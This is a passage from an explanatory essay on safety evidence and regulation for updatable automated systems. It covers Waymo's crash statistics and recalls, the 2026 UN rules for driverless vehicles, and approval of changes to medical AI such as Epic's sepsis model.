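The intervals here come from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. For the three serious crashes, the upper limit is 8.8, the average that would produce three or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is 0.62, the average that would produce three or more only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both by 58 gives between 1% and 15% of the human rate. This treats the human rate as exactly known, which makes little difference because the human data cover billions of miles.

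Waymo builds the human benchmark in four steps:

1. It takes police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways.
2. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. The average police-reported crash in the US involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting each crash once would make human drivers look almost twice as safe.
3. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city.
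4. For injury crashes, it assumes that 32% never reach the police, and raises the human rate to match.

The fourth step raises the human injury rate by 47%. Without it, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Location could matter more, since the benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. But Waymo's San Francisco rate is 66% below even the Phoenix benchmark, so the weighting is unlikely to explain the result. The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages.

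The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, independently reached a similar result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had, and 81% fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco the reduction in all reportable crashes was only 35%, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. The evidence is therefore stronger for injuries than for crashes in general.

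The advantage in injury crashes has also lasted. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier study that found an 80% reduction over 7.1 million miles, and the total distance has since grown 38-fold. But the reduction varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle hits another from behind. These rear-end crashes now make up about half of its injury crashes.

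Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would average about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of proof. Waymo acknowledges this and reports deaths together with serious injuries. It has had three such crashes where 58 would be expected, which is encouraging because most things that prevent serious injuries also prevent deaths.

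Waymo also simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them in the role of the driver who started the crash, and 82% in the role of the other driver. These results depend on how well the simulator represents a real crash. The comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so it provides no evidence about freeways, where speeds are higher.

### School buses and closed freeway lanes

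A recall of driverless software is a formal notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, that a product has a safety defect. Waymo owns all the cars, so it can update them itself, and it has often done so before filing the notice. These are its recalls from May 2025 to November 2026:

| Filed | Vehicles | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Could hit chains and gates across a road | Newer software, released from November 2024 |
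| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses | Update in November 2025 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | Limits on where and when cars drive, with a final fix to follow |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Update in June 2026 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving; no final fix yet |
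| November 2026 | 4,488 | Mishandled officers' directions at intersections | Update by 6 November |

The school-bus fault came from a change to a different part of the software. Waymo's cars are designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The software then classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking a priority vehicle, and they drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop sign out.

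Most of the fleet received that release in mid-September, and the first known case occurred on the 22nd. Engineers found the cause in October, and every car had a corrected version by 17 November. No collision resulted, but Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations from 25 September to 14 November.

Small trials mainly catch frequent faults, so a gradual rollout would probably have missed this one. The whole fleet received 12 citations in 50 days, or about 1.7 a week. If Waymo had tried the release on 5% of its cars for a week, the chance of even one citation would have been about 8%. Citations miss some violations, so the chance of noticing the fault would have been higher than that.

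Koopman, a longtime researcher of self-driving safety and emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, describes further violations after the update, up to 12 January 2026, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. He notes that in many of the videos the car never visibly stopped or even slowed. Waymo's account of cars that stop and then drive on does not explain those cases. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

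Waymo's first fix for freeway construction zones also failed to prevent further incidents. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars identified closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, changed the software to recognise construction zones better and slow down in them, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

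*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car drove onto the shoulder to get around police who were holding back traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered it, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. The state's restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

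The school-bus fault and some of the May freeway incidents happened because the software let one sensible rule override another. It prioritized staying out of a bus's way over staying stopped, and avoiding other freeway hazards over keeping out of a construction zone. Testing each rule separately could miss this kind of fault, which appears only when a situation triggers both rules. A system with 100 such rules has 4,950 pairs to check.

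The recall over officers' directions followed a collision in which a Waymo car was obeying an officer's signals when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, are also examining a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

### One fault in thousands of cars

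Seven Waymo cars could misunderstand a row of cones in the same way on one day because they all ran the same software. When a human driver makes that mistake, the next driver will usually get it right, because drivers differ in experience and attention. Still, human errors are not fully independent, since a badly placed sign can mislead many people.

A shared fault can make the worst day much worse without changing the average number of failures. Suppose a fleet has 4,000 cars, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of blocking a junction on any given day. If the cars fail independently, an average of four block junctions each day, and more than ten do so only about once a year. If all the failures instead come from one fault that appears only in conditions found on one day in 100, the average is still four a day, but 400 cars block junctions on the day those conditions occur.

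On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 customers, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests came in at once that the staff fell behind, and waiting cars held up traffic. The company suspended its service and said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

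The release criterion on improper stops covers this kind of problem, but a target rate based on ordinary days does not show what happens when hundreds of cars need help at once. Crash statistics also leave out most of the problem. They include crashes into a stopped Waymo car, but not the delay when one blocks a fire engine. Streetsblog NYC (2026) makes this criticism of the IIHS study, which counts only collisions.

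Shared software also lets every car benefit from one car's mistake. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40-mile-per-hour road, slowed down and drove in. The same day, Waymo restricted when and where all 3,791 of its driverless cars could use roads at risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). When a person drives into a flood, usually only that driver learns from it. But this advantage depends on the correction working, and problems remained after both the school-bus and construction-zone updates.

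### Safety performance indicators

A safety case depends on assumptions that may be false from the start or become false later. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, used to test one of these assumptions while the system is in service. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the matching claim in the safety case no longer holds, and the operator has to correct the system or restrict its use. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped to write, calls for such indicators.

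Here are some that would have applied to Waymo's incidents, with invented thresholds:

| Assumption in the safety case | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cars stay stopped for school buses | Illegal passes per stopped bus | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cars recognise closed freeway lanes | Entries into closed lanes per closure met | 1 in 10,000 |
| Remote staff can always answer quickly | Share of requests that wait over 30 seconds | 1 in 1,000 |

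Suppose the cars have met 2,000 stopped school buses and passed three illegally. Under the first assumption, the expected number of illegal passes would be 0.2, and the chance of three or more would be about 0.1%. The operator can therefore reject the assumption after three violations. If one violation in 1,000 injured a child, the problem would take about 1,000 violations on average to appear in the crash statistics.

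The indicator for remote staff measures how the whole service is organised, which no test of a single car can do. It would have to record the worst hour as well as the monthly average, because one bad evening might barely change the average.

Waymo's process has similar elements. To judge how well its cars follow traffic rules, Waymo compares their success rates per encounter with targets. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes monitoring whether cars in service meet the metrics behind their approval. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) makes field evidence part of the safety argument after release, and the UN rules of 2026 also require monitoring. But Waymo has not published its thresholds, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the school-bus violations crossed one in September 2025, or what Waymo had committed to do if they did.

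Indicators also test only the assumptions that somebody has written down, so there would have been no threshold for a citywide power cut if nobody had considered that possibility.

### The argument over averages

When a television station in Austin asked about the school buses, Waymo replied that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers do. The argument behind this reply is that total harm matters most. Human drivers covering the same miles would have had about 840 more injury crashes. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much safer ones. On this view, taking the cars off the road because of a visible but harmless fault would lead to more injuries.

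Koopman objects that a good record does not entitle a driver to pass a stopped school bus, and that a driverless car should be at least as safe as a careful, competent human in any specific situation. Koopman focuses on clear-cut cases that a reasonable human would easily handle, which makes this standard more practical than one applied to every situation. That would be too strict, since every driver is worse than others at something.

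The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Koopman proposed restrictions rather than a shutdown. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school-bus hours, and Koopman suggested avoiding bus routes and stops or using safety drivers near them. Either restriction would have kept most of the benefit in Waymo's figures, but Waymo declined the district's request. Favarò and colleagues call the choice between averages and individual events a false one and argue for using both. Waymo later decided to stop driving on freeways but continue on city streets. Like Koopman's proposal, this restricted the cars in some places and kept them running elsewhere.

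Averages are especially poor at showing a small, concentrated risk. Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93, a reduction of 93%. If a car had also injured a child at a school bus, the reduction would have been 91%.

Koopman also compares Waymo's violation rate with that of human drivers. Austin's cameras had caught 24 violations by a Waymo fleet of about 200 cars, or 12 per 100 cars, compared with about one per 100 cars driven by people. But taxis drive farther than private cars, and if they drive four times as far, the gap per mile is threefold rather than twelvefold. Violations per stopped bus would be a fairer measure. Koopman's comparison of repeat offences is more informative. About 98% of the human drivers who received a violation did not receive a second.

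Koopman also objects that most of Waymo's miles came from older software. Waymo answers that dividing the record by version would leave too few miles for reliable statistics. This problem is shrinking as the fleet grows. Quartz (2026) reported over 220 million miles by March, which means the cars drove roughly 50 million more in the following three months, or 17 million a month. Over 17 million miles, human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes and Waymo, at its usual rate, about 11. A month of driving on one version can therefore be enough to show that it injures people less often than human drivers do. A month is too short to show anything useful about deaths, since human drivers would average only about 0.2 over that distance.

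Koopman says that "no one has enough data to know anything about fatalities yet", as quoted in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies to broader doubts about the data. Waymo must report every serious incident, anyone can download the records, and outside reviewers have found occasional errors in them. Both can be right, because the evidence is strong on injuries but still limited on deaths.

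Critics also dispute which human drivers to use for comparison. Impact NYC, a New York group, claimed that Waymo has a higher rate of serious crashes than the city's taxis and other for-hire cars. Miller rejects this claim in the newsletter *Changing Lanes*. Waymo reports one serious crash per 90 million miles. A human taxi fleet would need an extraordinary record to beat that, so the group's claim probably depends on counting crashes differently. Waymo points out that no public data exist for a proper comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

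Driverless taxi companies have to report crashes but not mileage, so the IIHS researchers could calculate an average crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily.

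## The UN rules of 2026 for driverless vehicles

Waymo wrote its own release criteria and keeps their thresholds private. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted the first worldwide rules for driverless vehicles. The rules require a manufacturer to explain why its system is safe enough and to keep reporting on the system after release.

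The rules cover cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles that have an automated driving system, which performs the whole driving task while it is switched on. Some of these systems require a person to take over when prompted, and others don't need anyone in the vehicle. The rules don't cover driver-assistance systems, which a person has to supervise throughout.

### Two regulations under two treaties

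The forum adopted the same requirements in two separate votes, because two treaties with overlapping memberships govern vehicle rules. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives the voting figures:

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Vote on 24 June | Unanimous, with over half of the 62 parties taking part | 13 countries in favour, including the US, Canada and China |
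| Effect | An authority approves a type of vehicle, and other parties accept it without further checks | Each party starts the process of bringing the rules into its national law |
| Start | 30 January 2027, unless too many parties object | No common date |

No. 185 can enter into force only after the parties have had six months to object, a period the United Nations (2026) set out in a treaty notice of 30 July. The regulation is blocked if more than one-fifth of the parties object, which means at least 13 of the 62. That looks unlikely after the unanimous vote in June. A country can also accept the regulation but choose not to apply it from the date it takes effect.

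The US, Canada and China do not belong to the 1958 Agreement. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country that cannot adopt a global technical regulation must explain why to the forum in writing. No new requirements therefore apply to driverless cars in the US yet. China, however, published a mandatory standard on 30 July that applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

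### What a manufacturer has to show before release

According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the general standard requires driverless vehicles to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". Waymo's collision-avoidance tests use a similar standard.

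The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American carmakers' trade group, quotes the draft's requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". The system must also obey traffic rules, and after a crash the vehicle must stay where it is unless a road safety agent directs it to move. If the system fails or reaches the edge of its operating domain, it must bring the vehicle to a safer state, such as a stop at the roadside.

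To show that a system meets these requirements, the manufacturer has to do five things before release.

The company first needs a safety management system, a set of policies and procedures for finding and controlling risks from development to the end of service. For this requirement, auditors examine the company rather than the car, checking, for example, that the people who make safety decisions have the right qualifications and experience.

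The manufacturer then writes a safety case for each automated driving feature. The safety case for a motorway driving feature might include the claim that the vehicle stops for a broken-down car in its lane at night, an argument that its sensors can see far enough to do so, and test results as evidence.

Much of that evidence comes from simulation, so the manufacturer must also show that its simulator is credible. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment, proposed two weeks before the vote, that requires manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools.

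The manufacturer has to test on tracks and real roads as well as in simulation, and the authority may run its own tests to confirm the results.

Finally, the vehicle needs a recorder for safety-relevant data. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a May amendment that set image recording to run from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. At 50 kilometres an hour, the seven seconds before the event cover roughly the last 100 metres of the approach.

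### Reporting after release

The rules divide reportable events into critical and significant occurrences. A critical occurrence is broadly a serious crash. The thresholds include an injury that needs medical attention, damage that requires a vehicle to be towed, and a sharp enough change of speed on impact. Significant occurrences are a wider, less severe class, which the Alliance for Automotive Innovation criticises for having no quantitative definition.

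According to Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, the manufacturer promptly notifies the authority of a critical occurrence, follows up with a short-term report on both critical and significant occurrences, and periodically reports on broader trends.

The carmakers consider the thresholds too low. They point out that "medical attention" could include a person who gets a bandage at a pharmacy, and that a driverless car may need a tow after a minor knock that damages a sensor. Towing is indeed a poor measure of severity for a car that cannot move without its sensors. But minor injuries are useful evidence because they are common. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, comparing a driverless car with human drivers takes about 70 times as many miles for deaths as for injuries.

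The existing UN rule on crash recorders contains no suitable speed threshold for buses and larger trucks, according to a European Commission proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Under the proposal, manufacturers could choose their own threshold for these vehicles but would not have to.

Authorities analyse and evaluate the reports, and the manufacturer has to find and correct the faults, according to a diagram in *レベル３，４自動運転に関する国際基準* (2026) by Japan's transport ministry, MLIT. An authority that has approved a vehicle under the 1958 Agreement can also withdraw the approval if the vehicle no longer conforms to it. The link between a worrying report and the withdrawal of approval is still weak, and the European Commission proposed strengthening it in October.

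### One software update under the rules

Suppose a company runs 100 driverless taxis in a country that applies No. 185, and two of them hit cyclists who ride out from behind parked vans. Both cyclists need treatment. The company would go through these steps:

1. It notifies the authority of two critical occurrences and follows up with fuller reports.
2. Its engineers study the recorded images, find that the software predicts the cyclists' movements too late, and retrain that part. The safety management system has to connect monitoring and analysis to updates of this kind.
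3. They test the new version. If the simulator's documented limits exclude partly hidden cyclists, they need track tests for those cases. They also have to repeat tests of other behaviour that the retraining might have changed.
4. They revise the safety case wherever its claims or evidence depended on the old version.
5. The company tells the authority about the change. Under the usual UN procedure, the authority decides whether the existing approval still covers the vehicle or whether it needs more evidence.
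6. The company releases the update and monitors the cars again.

The authority's decision is the hardest part because a change to one behaviour can damage another, as Waymo's school-bus fault showed. Treating every update as a new vehicle will delay safety fixes, but if the authority accepts the company's word that a change is minor, it may miss the updates that matter most.

Monitoring would not quickly correct a wrong decision for a fleet this small. If each taxi drives 150 miles a day, the fleet covers 450,000 miles in 30 days. Human drivers would average 1.7 injury crashes over that distance, at the rate of about 3.8 per million miles used in Waymo's comparison. A fleet no safer than human drivers would still have an 18% chance of no injury crashes in those 30 days, and by the end of them the company may have released another update.

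### Why the drafters did not write a driving test

A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the regulations rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A fixed test has the advantages that everyone takes the same one and an authority can see whether a vehicle passed.

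The main argument for this choice is that vehicles and roads vary so much. In 2020 the forum agreed a rule for automated driving on motorways and similar roads (MLIT, 2026), but it had none for ordinary streets. A regulator can list many of the situations that arise on a motorway, but nobody can do the same for a city. A company that knows which situations will be tested can tune its software to pass without making it much better at handling others. A low-speed shuttle and a long-distance truck would also need different tests.

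A single limit on the crash rate would not work well either. The human injury rate that Waymo uses as a benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so one number would be too lenient in some places or too strict in others. Testing before release also could not show that a car meets a limit on deaths.

The drafters therefore left manufacturers to decide how to compare their systems with a competent and careful driver. Under the draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, no method is presumed better than the others, but manufacturers should explain their choice. This allows better methods to come into use without a new vote, but it also allows two companies to meet the same legal standard by comparing their systems with different hypothetical drivers.

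### Who checks the evidence

Carmakers and consumer advocates both complain that there is no agreed way to measure whether a vehicle meets the standard of a competent and careful driver, but they disagree about the remedy. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which supported adopting the rules, wants measurable criteria for particular scenarios and wants manufacturers to keep certifying their own vehicles, as they do in the US. It also objects that the rules on simulation prescribe too much about a company's internal methods without defining how much validation is sufficient.

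Consumer Reports wants independent experts to examine each safety case, and warns that safety cases could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations". This applies mainly to the US, because an authority reviews the safety case under No. 185. In countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, outsiders might not read a safety case until something goes wrong.

Even a diligent authority depends on evidence that the manufacturer produces and selects. It can repeat some of the tests, but a small random sample can easily miss errors. If 1% of the manufacturer's reported results are wrong and the authority repeats 50 tests chosen at random, it has about a 40% chance of finding even one error. For a 95% chance, it would have to repeat 299. The authority would do better to repeat the tests where the safety case looks weakest, but choosing them takes staff who understand the technology.

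The carmakers doubt that outside testers always have that skill. Mutual recognition under the 1958 Agreement makes this a problem for other countries too, because a vehicle that one weak authority approves can be sold in every country that applies the regulation. In January, Switzerland asked whether the provision on authorities' competence also applied to authorities that receive approvals from elsewhere. Britain's delegate answered that it applied only to those that grant them.

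I think this makes the auditors' competence more important than the wording of the safety case requirements.

### The American duty to report crashes

Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The order is broader than the UN rules because it covers driver assistance, but it is otherwise much narrower. It requires no safety case or prior approval, and companies don't have to report a car that breaks a traffic law without crashing. Under the UN rules, such a violation could count as a significant occurrence or appear in a periodic report on trends.

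Consumer Reports wants the American reports to include the miles driven, whether the car had left its operating domain, and whether remote staff were helping it. The carmakers mainly want to avoid reporting the same crash twice and would like the UN thresholds to match the American ones.

In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) sought to extend the order's reporting requirements for three years, while reducing the amount of reporting and focusing it more on safety-critical information. It is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases and safety management. The comment period runs until July 2027.

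### The amendments proposed in October 2026

The drafting group met in Sydney from 6 to 9 October to plan a second phase of the rules, before the first had taken effect. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the proposals, including an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, proposed by the European Commission. This would fill a gap shown by Waymo's trouble during the San Francisco power cut.

Besides stopping a fleet, such a plan needs someone to decide when the cars may start again. Britain's list of shortcomings in the text includes the lack of provisions for reactivating a system after a fault clears. The text also does not require the vehicle to record a remote termination, in which someone switches off the driving system from a distance. Britain also suggested considering rules for how vehicles behave when expected remote help does not arrive.

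Several proposals concern reporting. The Commission wants measurable criteria for each class of occurrence, speed-change thresholds for every type of vehicle, and explicit steps from a report to corrective action and a review of the approval. Britain found that the definition of a critical occurrence, which triggers the most urgent reports, was logically inconsistent. The Commission also proposed confidentiality rules for sharing data. Sharing matters because five similar crashes in five countries may look like isolated accidents to each authority.

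The Commission also wants manufacturers to track leading indicators, which measure risky behaviour before it causes a crash. It tested some on American data from human drivers, which included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best measure, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, ranked a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88% of the time. A measure of that accuracy might flag 80% of crashes but also about 20% of normal driving. It would therefore be poor at identifying individual dangerous moments, but could show within days that a new software version follows other cars more closely than the previous one.

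Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing the car's actions. Investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident in such a model, and engineers may be unable to reproduce it. Japan proposed identifying the issues first and deciding on amendments later.

The group expects intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029, so the first approvals under No. 185 will probably come before any of these changes. At a separate meeting on AI in late October, the Netherlands proposed auditing how a company manages its data, training, testing and changes to its models, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Authorities would then not need to issue a new approval for each model update. Approving changes to medical devices in advance has a similar aim. Companies could correct faults sooner,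 but authorities would have to rely on an audit of procedures to catch bad updates that reassessing the vehicle might have found.

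## Medical software that changes after approval

Medicine already has a way to approve software updates in advance, as the Netherlands proposed for vehicles. Software that reads scans or predicts which patients will get worse may stay in use for years, while patients, equipment and medical practice change. Manufacturers can retrain it to keep up, but the retrained version is not the one the regulator examined.

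### Epic's sepsis model before and during COVID-19

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages organs and can kill within days. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

The arrival of COVID-19 caused a measurable drift in a sepsis model's alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported receiving too many.

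Part of the rise came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which left a sicker group of patients. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to about 14% (953 of 6,634). The rest came from additional alerts, either because new patients were sicker or because COVID-19 produces signs that the model associates with sepsis. The study counted alerts without checking them against diagnoses, so it doesn't show whether they became less accurate.

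Drift probably did not cause a better-known failure of the same model. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In an outside test on 38,455 hospital stays, the AUROC was 0.63. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false.

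The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap between claimed and measured accuracy to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when doctors began treating it, so the model partly predicted what doctors already knew. The model was probably this inaccurate from the start. To measure drift, testers need to apply the same definition at the same hospital at two times.

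### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

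Performance still depends heavily on the hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those thresholds, only 13 to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff have to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one patient who will develop sepsis within four hours.

These figures also leave out some of the patients who became ill soonest. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the study excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

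### Approving future changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan is an exception. The manufacturer lists future changes in the plan, the FDA reviews it with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* traces the idea to a 2019 FDA proposal, which Congress put into law in 2022.

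FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, and FDA kept all three when it reissued the guidance in August 2025. One of its examples is software for intensive care that reads heart, blood pressure and oxygen signals and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. With invented figures, the plan might contain the following:

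1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer will retrain the model on new data from the same signals, about once a year, and send the same update to every hospital. The aim is fewer false alarms, with almost no loss of sensitivity (the share of unstable patients that the software catches), which is 90% in the original.
2. **Modification protocol.** This sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The test patients must be different from the training patients. To pass, a new version must have significantly fewer false alarms, and the test must show that its sensitivity is less than 3 percentage points below the original's. The protocol also covers how to inform users, monitor the update and return to an earlier version.
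3. **Impact assessment.** This weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests control the risks. For example, retraining might make the software worse at catching instability in very old patients, so the protocol tests them separately.

Suppose retraining cuts false alarms by a third, and the test rules out a sensitivity loss of more than 2 points. The manufacturer then updates the label, tells users, records the change and releases the new version without a new submission.

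If the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new submission to claim this, because the plan did not include prediction or a method for testing it. Even a planned change needs a new submission if the manufacturer cannot follow the protocol. In another FDA example, a company retrains ventilator software as planned but needs a new submission because it has to judge the results against a different reference standard.

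The monitor example compares each new version with the original device. This is important because if each version only had to come within 3 percentage points of the one before, five updates could lower the sensitivity from 90% to 75% without failing a test.

### A real update to lung-scan software

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 2, developed under an authorised plan, also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same 300 patients. Some of the researchers work for Imvaria.

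Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%. Specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly clears, rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. Both gains were too small to distinguish from chance, but the plan did not require an improvement. Version 2 had to meet the original device's targets, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%, and neither measure could fall more than 10 points below version 1's. It met both targets, and the 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points, well within the 10-point limit, to a gain of 9.1 points.

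A 10-point margin is generous for software that catches only 41% of cases, because that margin alone would allow a fall to almost 31%. But a narrower margin requires far more patients. If two equally good versions disagree on one in ten patients with the disease, a test needs about 62 patients with the disease to have an 80% chance of passing the new version at a 10-point margin, and about 690 at a 3-point margin.

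The 300 patients came from registries and trials that collected cases between 2005 and 2018. The comparison shows that version 2 is no worse than version 1 on those patients, but it doesn't show that either version performs as well with today's patients and scanners. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data. Using newer data would deal with this problem but make results harder to compare over time.

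### How many devices have plans

Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one. The figures come from *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* by Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), who could not identify what was stopping manufacturers from using them. One likely reason is that a company has to know which changes it will want before it sells the device.

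Devices that learn continuously seem to be rare. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing adaptive medical AI, counts more than 1,500 devices with FDA authorisation by June 2026, and notes that manufacturers generally lock them after approval. The FDA will consider plans for software that updates itself, even differently at each hospital, and suggests that manufacturers limit what such updates may change. But a device that updates itself every night also needs to be reliably tested every night against correct answers, which hospitals often don't have in time.

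### The European rules and their dates

The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the law. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, changes that the manufacturer defined and documented at the first assessment are exempt, but the Act doesn't specify how much detail the manufacturer has to give. The FDA's guidance is much more specific.

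The Act also requires makers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, as the UN rules do for driverless vehicles. None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. An amending law, dated 24 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed several of the Act's deadlines. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) gives August 2028 as the new date for high-risk medical devices. The European Commission must decide by 2 August 2027 where existing device law gives enough protection to replace parts of the Act.

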